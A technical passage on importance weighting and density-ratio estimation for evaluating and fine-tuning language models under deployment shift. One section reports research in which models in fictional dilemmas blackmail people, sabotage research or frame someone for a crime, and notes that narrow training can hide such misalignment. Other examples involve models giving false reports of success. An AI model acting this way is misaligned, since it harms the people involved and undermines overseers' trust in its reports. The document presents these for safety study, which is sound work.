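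*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (Antipov, Palma and colleagues, 2026) trains one generative model on both datasets, with a label for each, instead of using a path between the two distributions. The method tracks the log ratio as an example gradually turns into random noise, where the two distributions coincide. On 320-dimensional Gaussians about 80 nats apart, the best variant's estimates of the log ratio were off by 1.16 nats on average, compared with 2.15 for a version of Yu and colleagues' method and 26.68 for a classifier.

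These results are less useful for weighting prompts than they appear. They measure the average log ratio, in which errors on individual examples can cancel. Weighting uses each example's own ratio, and an error of 1 nat there changes the weight by a factor of 2.7. The experiments with reported numbers used Gaussians, images, tables and gene-expression data, not text. And if two sets of prompts are 100 nats apart, even exact ratios would leave almost no source prompt with a useful weight. It usually makes more sense to look for features in which the two sets of prompts are closer together.

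### What to compute the ratio from

Changing the features can't bring the samples closer unless it discards information, so choosing features means choosing which information to lose. Choi and colleagues transform the data with an invertible neural network before estimating the ratio. The transformation leaves the true ratio unchanged, and in their experiments it made the ratio easier to learn. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that an invertible transformation also leaves the KL divergence unchanged, and in their 200-nat test the method gave an estimate of 15.

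| Features | What they discard | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Nothing | Trivial differences, such as a new prompt template, separate the samples |
| Embeddings | Whatever the embedding model fails to encode | With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the samples may still separate |
| Reduced embeddings | Directions in which the embeddings vary little | One of those directions may be what distinguishes the prompts that cause failures |
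| Loss values or model scores | Everything about the input except the model's reaction to it | Confident mistakes look like confident correct answers |

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) calls estimating the density ratio from raw prompts infeasible and trains its classifier on embeddings instead, but notes that a large shift still makes the ratios very uneven. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that ratio estimates based on embeddings collapsed for three of four guard models.

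Reduced embeddings keep only the main directions of variation, usually found by principal component analysis (PCA). *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) used PCA and the relative density ratio to transfer comparisons of language models from one medical topic to another. Reweighted questions on clinical knowledge gave nearly the same comparisons as actual questions on college medicine. For medical genetics, where the reduced embeddings overlapped less, the reweighted and actual results differed noticeably.

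Scores reduce the input much further. Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, used labelled clean images to estimate how often an image classifier's shortlist of one to three labels would omit the correct label on corrupted images. They compared weights computed from the classifier's embeddings with weights computed from its ten class scores, sorted by size. The sorted scores gave the more accurate estimate in 71 of 90 settings. For one classifier with a one-label shortlist, the average error was 4.7 percentage points with scores, 8.2 with embeddings and 14.7 without weights, in settings where the embeddings of clean and corrupted images overlapped reasonably well.

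Their analysis splits the error that remains with unlimited test data into two parts. The first is the error in estimating the ratio of the chosen features, counted only on examples where the system fails. The second is the bias from the choice of features, which is the difference in failure rate between target and source inputs with the same features. Using scores as the features reduces the estimation error but can increase the bias. In 62 of the 90 settings, the score-based estimate was still too low, and the size of the error closely tracked how much more often the classifier erred on corrupted images than on clean ones with similar scores.

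The same could happen to the guard model that labels a false report of success as safe. If it does so confidently, the exchange has the same score as thousands of harmless ones, and weights based on scores can't distinguish it from them. In deployment, the features must also be available without labels, so they can't include the true loss on new inputs. Training data do have labels, so IW-DPO, an importance-weighted method for training on human preferences, can use loss and reward values.

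### Signs of a bad estimate

An engineer can check several things without knowing the true ratio:

- The classifier's AUC on held-out data, which is the probability that it scores a random target input above a random source input. Meghrazi and Li treat 0.95 or more as a warning. Above that level, the weighted estimates understated the total miss rate by between 21% and 87%, depending on the classifier and the length of the shortlist. One of their other methods also failed at an AUC of 0.941, so values just under the line are not safe either.
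- The average weight on held-out source inputs, before any rescaling. It should be close to 1. An average of 0.2 means that the source lacks many of the target's inputs or that the classifier has separated the samples too sharply.
- The average log ratio on held-out target inputs, which estimates the KL divergence. In the table of Gaussian tests, the single classifier gave 20 to 29 nats for true values from 100 to 356. An estimate in the twenties may therefore mean only that the true value is large.
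- The weighted shares of categories that the classifier did not use. If half of deployment prompts are in Swahili, about half of the total source weight should be on Swahili prompts.
- The weights after refitting with a different random seed or a different penalty on large parameters. If individual weights change several-fold, the training settings are determining them more than the data are.

An AUC near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because a classifier with crude features can miss a real difference, as happened with the two sets of mathematics problems.

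Passing these checks doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the failure rate, because the estimate depends on the share of the total weight that falls on failures. Meghrazi and Li show this with a classifier of dried beans and a simulated shift towards beans it often misclassifies. The true error rate after the shift was 27.4%, and the weighted estimate was 19.3%. They then calibrated the classifier that supplied the weights, so that its outputs better matched real frequencies. The weights became more accurate on average, but the estimate fell to 15.3%.

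The 20 failures in the Swahili example have a weight of 10 each. If an estimator gives them a weight of 5 instead, the estimated failure rate falls from 10.5% to 5.8% after rescaling, even if the other 1,980 weights are exactly right. When time is short, an engineer should focus on checking the failures' weights by hand, asking whether similar prompts are as common in deployment as those weights imply.

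## How many samples the weights leave

Even exact weights can give a poor estimate, because a few heavily weighted prompts can decide the result of a test.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones. To derive it, treat the weights as fixed and suppose that the n losses are independent with the same variance σ². Then

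Var(Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i) = σ² · Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)².

A plain average of k losses has variance σ²/k, so the two are equally precise when k is

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

This is n if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one weight dwarfs the rest. It also equals n times the squared mean weight divided by the mean squared weight. Exact density ratios average 1 over the source, so for large n only the mean squared weight matters. The chi-squared divergence is the amount by which it exceeds 1:

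χ²(q‖p) = E_p[(w − 1)²] = E_p[w²] − 1, and so ESS ≈ n / (1 + χ²).

In the Swahili example, the mean squared weight is 5.26, so the 2,000 test prompts have an ESS of about 380. Many real evaluations keep a larger share of their sample. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which used weights to control for differences in accuracy between language models, reports a median ESS of 90% of the sample over 120 comparisons, with a minimum of 14%.

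The formula leaves out the losses. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), the formula is a good guide to the variance when the weights and the quantity being averaged are only weakly correlated. In safety tests they are often strongly correlated, because the model fails most on prompts that were rare in the data. The standard error of the 10.5% estimate is about 2.0 percentage points. It would be 1.6 points with 380 prompts taken directly from deployment, and about 230 such prompts would give 2.0.

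*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) suggests multiplying each weight by the size of its loss before applying the formula. For a failure rate, this leaves only the weights of the failures. The 39 failures in the example have an ESS of 22, which implies a relative error of roughly a fifth.

A low ESS can also be a false alarm. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, drew from a Gaussian centred at 2.326 to estimate properties of one centred at 0. The ESS formula gives an effective sample size of only about 0.4% of the number of draws. Compared with direct sampling, this method reduced the variance of the estimated probability of exceeding 2.326 by a factor of 37, but increased the variance of the estimated mean by a factor of 1,433.

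### Two Gaussians

Let the source be a Gaussian centred at 0 and the target one centred at m, both with variance 1. The weight is w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2). Since E_p[exp(ax)] = exp(a²/2), the mean squared weight is

E_p[exp(2mx − m²)] = exp(2m² − m²) = exp(m²).

The KL divergence is m²/2. With 10,000 samples:

| Shift, m | Mean squared weight | ESS | KL divergence (nats) | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
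| 1 | 2.7 | 3,679 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 183 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 90 |

The largest of 10,000 draws from the source is usually around 3.8. About a fifth of the probability of a target centred at 3 lies above that value, so a typical sample contains no draws from that region.

A difference in variance can be worse than a shift in mean. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives the general formula for Gaussians, in which the mean squared weight is infinite once the target's variance is at least twice the source's. At exactly twice, with equal means, the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. The paper also shows that, for losses between −1 and 1, the weighted average, after dividing by the total weight, has a mean squared error of at most 4(1 + χ²)/n. This bound guarantees nothing when χ² is infinite, although the estimate may still be usable.

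### The exp(KL) theorem

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, explain why it can be. They measure the typical size of the error instead of its variance, which a few extremely rare and heavy items can inflate. Write D for KL(q‖p). If n = exp(D + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

average error ≤ ‖ℓ‖ · (exp(−t/4) + 2√P_q(log w > D + t/2)),

where ‖ℓ‖ is the root mean square loss under the target, which is at most 1 for a failure rate. P_q is the probability for an item drawn from the target. Conversely, if n = exp(D − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

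P(average weight ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P_q(log w ≤ D − t/2) / (1 − δ).

The weights should average 1, but with too few samples their average will probably be well below that. A system that always fails would then have an estimated failure rate well below 100%, because its estimate equals the average weight.

The bounds show that about exp(KL) samples are both necessary and sufficient if the source covers the target, the draws are independent, the weights are exact, and the log weight of an item drawn from the target stays close to its mean, which is the KL divergence. If the log weight typically varies by s, the theorem fixes the sample size only to within a factor of about exp(s) in either direction. The worst-case loss requires this many samples, but a particular loss may need fewer. Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight instead of the number of samples doesn't change the threshold.

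One of their examples compares 100 tosses of a fair coin with 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which gives a required sample size of about 3,700. Using the variance instead gives about 2.8 million. The variance never gives the smaller number, because KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), as Sanz-Alonso (2016) notes in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*.

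The bounds are too loose for planning a test, and Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make them tight. To make exp(−t/4) equal 0.05, t must be about 12, which multiplies the sample size by about 160,000.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, November 2026) replaced the approximate threshold with an exact condition. It considers a sequence of increasingly difficult problems of estimating an event's probability, such as the probability of a failure. Let w_A be the density ratio between the target restricted to items on which the event occurs and the source, evaluated at a random item from that restricted target. The estimate divided by the true probability converges to 1 if and only if w_A/n converges to 0 in distribution, so n must be much larger than the weight of nearly every item on which the event occurs.

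Drawing exp(KL) samples can be too few. In the Gaussian case with m = 3, taking the event to be "any input", the log weight under the target has mean 4.5, which is the KL divergence, and standard deviation 3. With n = exp(4.5), or about 90 samples, half of the target's probability is on inputs with weights larger than n. Reducing that share to about 2% requires n to be about exp(4.5 + 2 × 3), or 36,000.

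### Long responses

A response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so its KL divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token, even if the tokens depend on one another. At 0.05 nats per token, a 400-token response has a divergence of 20 nats, so reweighting needs about exp(20), or 5 × 10⁸, samples.

The ESS is worse still. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that for K independent, identically distributed tokens, the fraction of samples left is (1 + χ²)^(−K), where χ² is the divergence for one token. For small shifts χ² is about twice the KL divergence, so 0.05 nats corresponds to about 0.1:

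| Tokens | KL divergence (nats) | exp(KL) | Samples per effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 148 | 14,000 |
| 400 | 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The last column is only a rough guide, because tokens in real text are strongly correlated.

The figure of 0.05 nats per token may be too low. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte between fine-tuned models and their base models. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.1 nats per token, more than 20 times as much. But the total divergence may not grow steadily with length. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) measured the divergence token by token between a model tuned on human preferences and its reference model, and found that it was high in the early tokens and then fell sharply. If the first 50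 tokens average 0.2 nats and the other 350 average 0.005, the total is 11.75 nats, or about 130,000 samples. Adding up measured divergences is therefore better than multiplying one figure by the length.

Reinforcement learning has this problem even when the two distributions are meant to be identical. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calls plain importance weighting infeasible for this mismatch because long responses produce extreme weights. Capping or discarding those weights sometimes only delayed training collapse.

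Some of the variance is avoidable. If the quantity of interest depends only on the text up to token t, the ratios of later tokens add only noise. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) drops them, which lowers the variance and keeps the correction for the earlier text exact. Using token t's ratio alone lowers the variance further but adds bias, because it ignores how likely the preceding text was.

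### Trading variance for bias

Other remedies change the weights themselves. Suppose that a group of prompts makes up 0.01% of the test data and 5% of deployment, and that the model fails on 40% of them. The group's weight is 500, and it should add 2 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. With 10,000 test prompts:

| Method | Weight on the group | Average contribution (percentage points) | Bias |
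|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 500 | 2.00 | None |
| Self-normalised | 500 before rescaling | 1.9 | Shrinks as 1/n |
| Clipped at 20 | 20 | 0.08 | Remains at any n |
| Flattened to the square root | 22 | 0.09 | Remains at any n |
| Relative ratio, α = 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.04 | Remains at any n |
| 10% of prompts drawn from deployment | 9.8 | 2.00 | None |

**Self-normalising** divides the weighted sum by the total weight instead of by n. It is necessary when the engineer knows the ratio only up to a constant factor, and it keeps a failure rate between 0 and 1. It biases the estimate downward if failures have the heavy weights, but only by about 0.02 percentage points in the Swahili example.

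Self-normalising can do badly on small probabilities, because the total weight fluctuates with draws that have nothing to do with the event. Hesterberg estimated a 1% tail probability from n = 40 draws centred on the tail. The root mean square error was 0.26 percentage points when he divided by n and 2.0 when he self-normalised, compared with 1.6 for ordinary sampling. He recommends dividing by n for small probabilities and, for most other quantities, a regression adjustment that uses the fact that the weights should average 1.

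**Flattening** raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian case, this is equivalent to centring the target at αm. With m = 3 and α = 0.5, the ESS rises from 1.2 to about 1,050, but the estimate describes a distribution centred at 1.5. In the Swahili example, square-root weights give a failure rate of 4.5% after rescaling, instead of 10.5%. Setting α to 0 makes all the weights 1. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that this removes the variance due to the weights but adds a bias that grows with the mismatch.

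Some training methods use α = 1/T for a response of T tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. *VESPO* (2026) points out that the bias then depends on length. If every token has a ratio of 1.05, the true weight is 2.7 for 20 tokens and 3 × 10⁸ for 400, but the geometric mean is 1.05 for both.

**Mixture weights** come in two forms that are easy to confuse because they share the formula q/(αq + (1 − α)p) and its upper limit of 1/α. The relative density ratio applies these weights to the existing data, and α balances stability against bias, as λ does in *TILT*. Hesterberg's defensive mixture also changes the data by drawing a share α of the sample from the target, so the estimate stays unbiased when the engineer divides the weighted sum by n.

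With α = 0.1, the group's weight is 9.8 in both cases, but 10,000 prompts from the defensive mixture contain about 51 from the group, while 10,000 source prompts contain about one. Hesterberg generally uses a share between 0.1 and 0.5. Someone has to label the responses to the added deployment prompts, but this is the only method in the table that supplies new evidence about the group.

### Why clipping is dangerous for safety

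Clipping replaces every weight above a cap c with c. Its bias is

−Σ_{w(x)>c} (q(x) − c · p(x)) · ℓ(x).

Since a failure rate can't be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate. It has the largest effect where inputs are much more common in deployment than in the data, which is where off-distribution failures are likely. In the example, clipping removes (5% − 20 × 0.01%) × 40%, or 1.92 of the 2 percentage points that the group contributes to the estimate. If the model fails on 0.1% of other prompts, the estimated overall rate falls from about 2.1% to about 0.18%, and a team with a release limit of 1% would approve the model.

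Clipping the weights raises the effective sample size (ESS), the usual diagnostic. The expected ESS formula gives about 390 of the 10,000 prompts with exact weights and about 9,600 after clipping. But clipped weights can also make a guard model's blocking threshold too lenient.

Clipping also affects rare responses more than common ones. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that during training, ratios vary most for low-probability tokens, so those tokens reach the cap most often. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cap that spreads the bias more evenly between likely and unlikely tokens. The cap does not change small weights, since raising them would add bias without addressing the unbounded variance.

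An evaluator who must clip the weights can still bound the error that clipping introduces. As with missing coverage, the amount by which the average clipped weight falls short of 1 is the share of deployment that the estimate leaves out. Here the average is 0.952, so the true failure rate can be at most 4.8 percentage points above the clipped estimate. Random variation in this average is only about 0.002, compared with 0.05 for the unclipped weights. The bound holds only if the overall scale of the weights is right, because an error of a few per cent in an estimated ratio would hide the shortfall.

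Exact weights don't make the original test precise either. With one prompt from the group in the sample, the group contributes either 0 or 5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. If the team instead tests 200 prompts from the group separately and multiplies their failure rate by 5%, the standard error of the contribution is about 0.17 percentage points.

### When the sample misses the heavy items

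There is a 37% chance that 10,000 source prompts include none from the group. Every weight in the sample is then 0.95, and the calculated ESS is 10,000, the maximum. With exactly one group prompt in the sample, the ESS drops to about 390, so the diagnostic looks best when the sample contains no data on the group.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a starker example. The source is uniform over N items, and the target puts slightly more than half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. With N at one million, 10,000 draws miss that item 99% of the time. When they do, all the weights are equal, and the self-normalised estimate leaves out more than half of the target's probability. The different diagnostic they had proposed, the expected share of the total weight held by the heaviest item, also fails on this example.

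Other formulas based on the weights have the same weakness. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) lists several, including one based on entropy and one based on the largest weight, and notes that they all depend only on the weights, not on where the samples lie. Elvira and colleagues point out that the ESS returns to n after resampling, because resampling duplicates items with large weights and then makes all weights equal.

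The problem also occurs with smooth distributions. For 10,000 draws and Gaussians 3 units apart, the ESS is 1.2 when calculated from the expected squared weight, but typically a few dozen when calculated from the draws themselves. In simulations with shifts of up to 3 and sample sizes of up to 256, Elvira and colleagues found that the ESS calculated from the draws was always higher than the true one, and that the gap widened as the shift grew.

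Even a very large sample can give too low an estimate of how many samples reweighting needs. Sanz-Alonso used 10⁸ draws to estimate the sample size that the chi-squared divergence requires for a shift of 3.5, and reported about 10⁴, but the exact formula gives about 170,000. The draws that contribute most to the mean squared weight lie near 7, but the largest of 10⁸ draws from the source is usually about 5.6.

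An evaluator who knows each category's share in the source and in deployment can avoid this by calculating the expected ESS before drawing any prompts. For the group above, that gives about 390, whether or not the sample contains any of its prompts. The evaluator can also calculate how many prompts to expect from each category. For this group, 10,000 × 0.01% is one prompt, which is too few to estimate a failure rate whatever weight it gets.

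## Reweighting training data and reward models

A team that knows which prompts are common in deployment can use importance weights to change the model as well as to estimate how often it fails. The usual way is to retrain the model on its existing data, multiplying each example's loss by its density ratio. Unlike an inference-time patch, this changes the model's parameters, so the team has to test the new model again.

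The most direct use of input weights is in retraining, because they influence a model's parameters during training but can't change which response a fixed model returns. A team can also use them to retrain a reward model without changing the language model.

### What a weight changes in training

Many developers fine-tune language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses. Each training example has a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label b, which is +1 if an annotator preferred y₁ and −1 if the annotator preferred y₂. The loss on the example is

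ℓ = −log σ(b · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))), where r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy of π from before training, and β is a positive constant. r acts as a reward, which is positive if training has made the response more likely. The loss falls as the preferred response's reward rises relative to the other response's.

Suppose annotators compared a detailed answer to a risky question with a more cautious one in 1,000 training examples, and preferred the detailed answer in 900 of them. In deployment, the operator's reviewers prefer the cautious answer 90% of the time. If the reward model can't distinguish the 900 examples from the other 100, minimizing the unweighted loss makes the detailed answer's reward higher by log 9, or about 2.2. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by its density ratio, which is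 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 for the 900 and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the 100. The weighted totals are then 100 and 900, so minimizing the weighted loss makes the cautious answer's reward higher by about 2.2.

The weights reverse the model's preference here because the labels conflict and the model can't fit them all. A model that can tell all 1,000 examples apart can fit every label, whatever the weights are.

### Weighting preference data with a deployment sample

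Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, apply weights to DPO in this way. Their method, IW-DPO, has four steps:

1. Collect a small sample from deployment. Each item has a prompt, two responses and a preference label, like the training data.
2. Run the current model on both datasets and reduce each example to one or two numbers. IW-DPO-L uses the example's loss, and IW-DPO-R uses the rewards of its two responses.
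3. Estimate the density ratio between the deployment sample and the training data from these numbers, which gives a weight for each training example.
4. Multiply each training example's DPO loss by its weight and update the model on the average. Since the numbers in step 2 depend on the model, compute new weights as training goes on.

In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) noticed a circular dependency. Estimating weights for complex data requires good features, which usually come from a trained model, but training that model well requires the weights. They first tried training a model on unweighted data and using its features to estimate the weights. These features were biased towards the training data, and the results were only slightly better than with no feature extractor. Alternating between estimating weights and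 training the model in every mini-batch worked better.

Weights computed from loss values are generally not true density ratios. Fang and colleagues only require the weighted average loss on the training data to match the average loss on the deployment sample for the model's current parameters. Many sets of weights can achieve this. Suppose that midway through training, the examples that favour the cautious answer have a loss of 1.0, as do some mislabelled examples, while the rest have a loss of 0.4 and the deployment sample averages 0.94. Putting 90% of the weight on the cautious examples and 10% on the rest matches this average, but so does putting the 90% on the mislabelled examples. Using two rewards retains more information, and the poster on IW-DPO reports clearer differences between the weights with rewards than with losses.

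Such weights are also unsuitable for estimating a failure rate, because they are fitted to one loss at one moment in training.

IW-DPO assumes that the support of the training data contains the support of the deployment data. Lodkaew and colleagues tested it in three scenarios:

| Intended model | Training data | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Helpful responses, some harmful and some harmless | Helpful and harmless responses |
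| Culturally aware | American and Indian preference labels | Indian preference labels |
| Scientific | Prompts about science fiction and about science | Prompts about science |

The poster reports an overall gain of about 4% over ordinary DPO in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response. The gain was larger in the harmlessness and science scenarios than in the cultural one. The choice of density-ratio estimator made no significant difference, perhaps because the ratio is easy to estimate when each example is only one or two numbers.

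In the cultural scenario, the shift is in the preference labels. Weights that depend only on the prompt and responses cannot correct this kind of shift, but IW-DPO's weights also depend on the label. IW-DPO can therefore give more weight to examples with Indian labels, provided that the training data contain some and that someone has labelled the deployment sample.

All three training sets contain data of the kind needed in deployment, so the tests meet the support assumption by design. Suppose a share s of the training examples is relevant in this sense and the rest never occur in deployment. The density ratio is then 1/s for the relevant examples and 0 for the others, and the effective sample size is s times the number of examples. Perfect weights would have the same effect as deleting the irrelevant examples. With 10,000 examples, this leaves 5,000 if half are relevant and 500 if 5% are.

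This may explain why IW-DPO's performance fell as the shift became more severe. It also suggests a simpler baseline. If the relevant examples are easy to identify, for instance by language, a team can select them directly without estimating weights.

Related methods need different data. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses training data generated by language models, and scales each example's loss by a classifier's estimate of its relevance to the target. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) instead trains for the worst case among distributions close to the training data. This approach suits a team that expects preferences to shift but has no sample from the new population. One of its two versions measures closeness by KL divergence,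 which allows no examples outside the support of the training data, so this version too can only reweight existing examples.

### Weights that fade during training

The effect of weighting also depends on how long training lasts. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from an unweighted one. Networks with different weights agreed about as often as networks with different random starting points.

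The effect of the weights faded because the network could fit all of its training data. This happened even when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the images wrong labels, since the network could memorise those too. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but how much it restored depended on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the density ratio. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, didn't restore it. Removing examples from one class did have a lasting effect.

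Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. An example's margin m measures how confidently the classifier gets it right, and the usual losses shrink roughly as exp(−m). Multiplying such a loss by a weight w gives

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log w. For w = 256 this is 5.5, which is more than half of a margin of 10 but about 5% of a margin of 100. Once a classifier separates the training data perfectly, its margins keep growing, so the weights matter less and less. For linear classifiers, Xu and colleagues prove that the boundary approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin, whatever the weights. The weights affect only how fast it gets there. If the data can't be separated, the weights have a permanent effect, as with the conflicting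 labels in the DPO example.

Their bound on the distance from the final boundary shrinks only as 1/log t after t training steps, so fading can be very slow.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that importance weighting fails because of the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. They propose a loss that shrinks as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m. A weight of 256 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, which matters as much for large margins as for small ones. In image experiments, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

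The best weights under the new loss may not be density ratios, though. Wang and colleagues analyse a linear classifier trained on classes with an imbalance of τ to 1 and tested on equal numbers of each. Their error guarantee requires weights of around τ³ on the rarer class. For an imbalance of 10 to 1, that is a weight of about 1,000, compared with the usual ratio of 10.

Language-model developers usually stop training long before the effect of the importance weights fades. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while BERT is usually fine-tuned for only three or four. DPO's loss has the exponential shape that causes this fading, but DPO training runs are also short.

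Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show that weights can make a difference in such runs. The shift they correct happens during training. The pairs in DPO's training data come from the reference model, and as the model in training moves away from it, those pairs become less typical of what the model now writes. DPO's built-in penalty for moving away then stops working properly. They multiply the loss by

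w = [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)],

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. If the two models have the same support, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new pairs from the current model. In practice they cap the weight, which adds some bias.

Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, was trained for one pass through a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the weighted version's responses better than the dataset's preferred responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. On a summarisation task with a small β, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version didn't decline over two passes.

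The weights seem to work partly by slowing training. Their average fell during training, so the training pairs had less and less influence on the parameters. A response that the current model would almost never write gets a weight near zero, which prevents further training on it. This helps avoid over-training, but that is a different benefit from learning to handle new inputs. The experiment also doesn't directly test fading, because these weights change with the model, whereas Byrd and Lipton's were fixed.

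A team can check whether the benefit of weighting fades in its own setting by training one model with the weights and one without, then comparing them on held-out deployment data at several points during training. If the gap closes as training continues, the benefit depends on when training stops. Repeating the heavily weighted examples won't help, because this is mathematically the same as weighting them, as Wang and colleagues point out.

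### Training on cases like the test

Even when the weights have their full effect, they fit the model to one target distribution. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* that the benefit of a close match can be limited. They didn't use importance weights, but they compared training data that closely resembled a safety test with data that didn't.

The test, from Anthropic, places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained on them, which reduced the rate only to 15%.

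They then added instructions encouraging ethical reasoning to the dilemmas, generated new responses, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses the assistant more often explained why it was refusing to misbehave. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times larger reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

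The most efficient dataset looked quite different from the test: it consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on three million tokens of this data worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. When the researchers skipped having Claude revise the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

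Importance weighting would probably have selected the wrong data here. If the test dilemmas were the target, a density ratio would give the advice conversations almost no weight, because they contain no tools and the assistant faces no dilemma of its own. The ratio measures how typical an example is of the target, not how much a model can learn from it. Reweighting also could not have turned the first set of responses into the second, because it changes only how much each example counts.

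Matching the target is sensible in some cases, and Kutasov and colleagues recommend it for narrow problems, such as a model's susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. For anything broader, a team that weights its training data to match a deployment sample should also test the model on cases unlike that sample.

### Reward models that go stale

The inputs to a reward model can shift even if users never change their behaviour. In the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers draw pairs of responses from a language model, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model on their choices. They then train the language model to earn high rewards. As this training continues, the language model's responses look less like those the reward model was trained on. The reward keeps rising, but quality as people judge it levels off or falls, which researchers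 call overoptimisation.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as covariate shift. A reward model can't express human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the original model's responses. A different approximation may be better for the current model's responses. Collecting more labels on the original model's responses won't close this gap.

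Let π₁ be the model that wrote the labelled responses and π_i the current one. The density ratio for a labelled pair is

w = [P(x) · π_i(y_w|x) · π_i(y_l|x) · P(y_w preferred)] / [P(x) · π₁(y_w|x) · π₁(y_l|x) · P(y_w preferred)].

The probability of the prompt cancels, and so does the probability that a person prefers y_w, since that depends only on the prompt and the two responses. This leaves the formula that Nguyen and colleagues use, with π₁ as the reference. It requires no new labels or ratio estimation, because both models' probabilities are known.

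In the failed function call example, suppose training has moved the model to the operator's preferred probabilities, so that a false report has a ratio of 0.14 and an honest one a ratio of 3. The weights for pairs are then:

| Pair | Weight |
|---|---|
| Two honest reports | 9 |
| One honest, one false | 0.43 |
| Two false reports | 0.02 |

The retrained reward model would mainly learn to distinguish better honest reports from worse ones, since that is now the more common comparison. The correction does not help with new kinds of prompt, because the prompt's probability cancels out. For example, if the labelled data contained no failed calls, reweighting would not add any.

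Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error. With N labelled pairs, weights of at most W and losses of at most C, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ 4W · R_N + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

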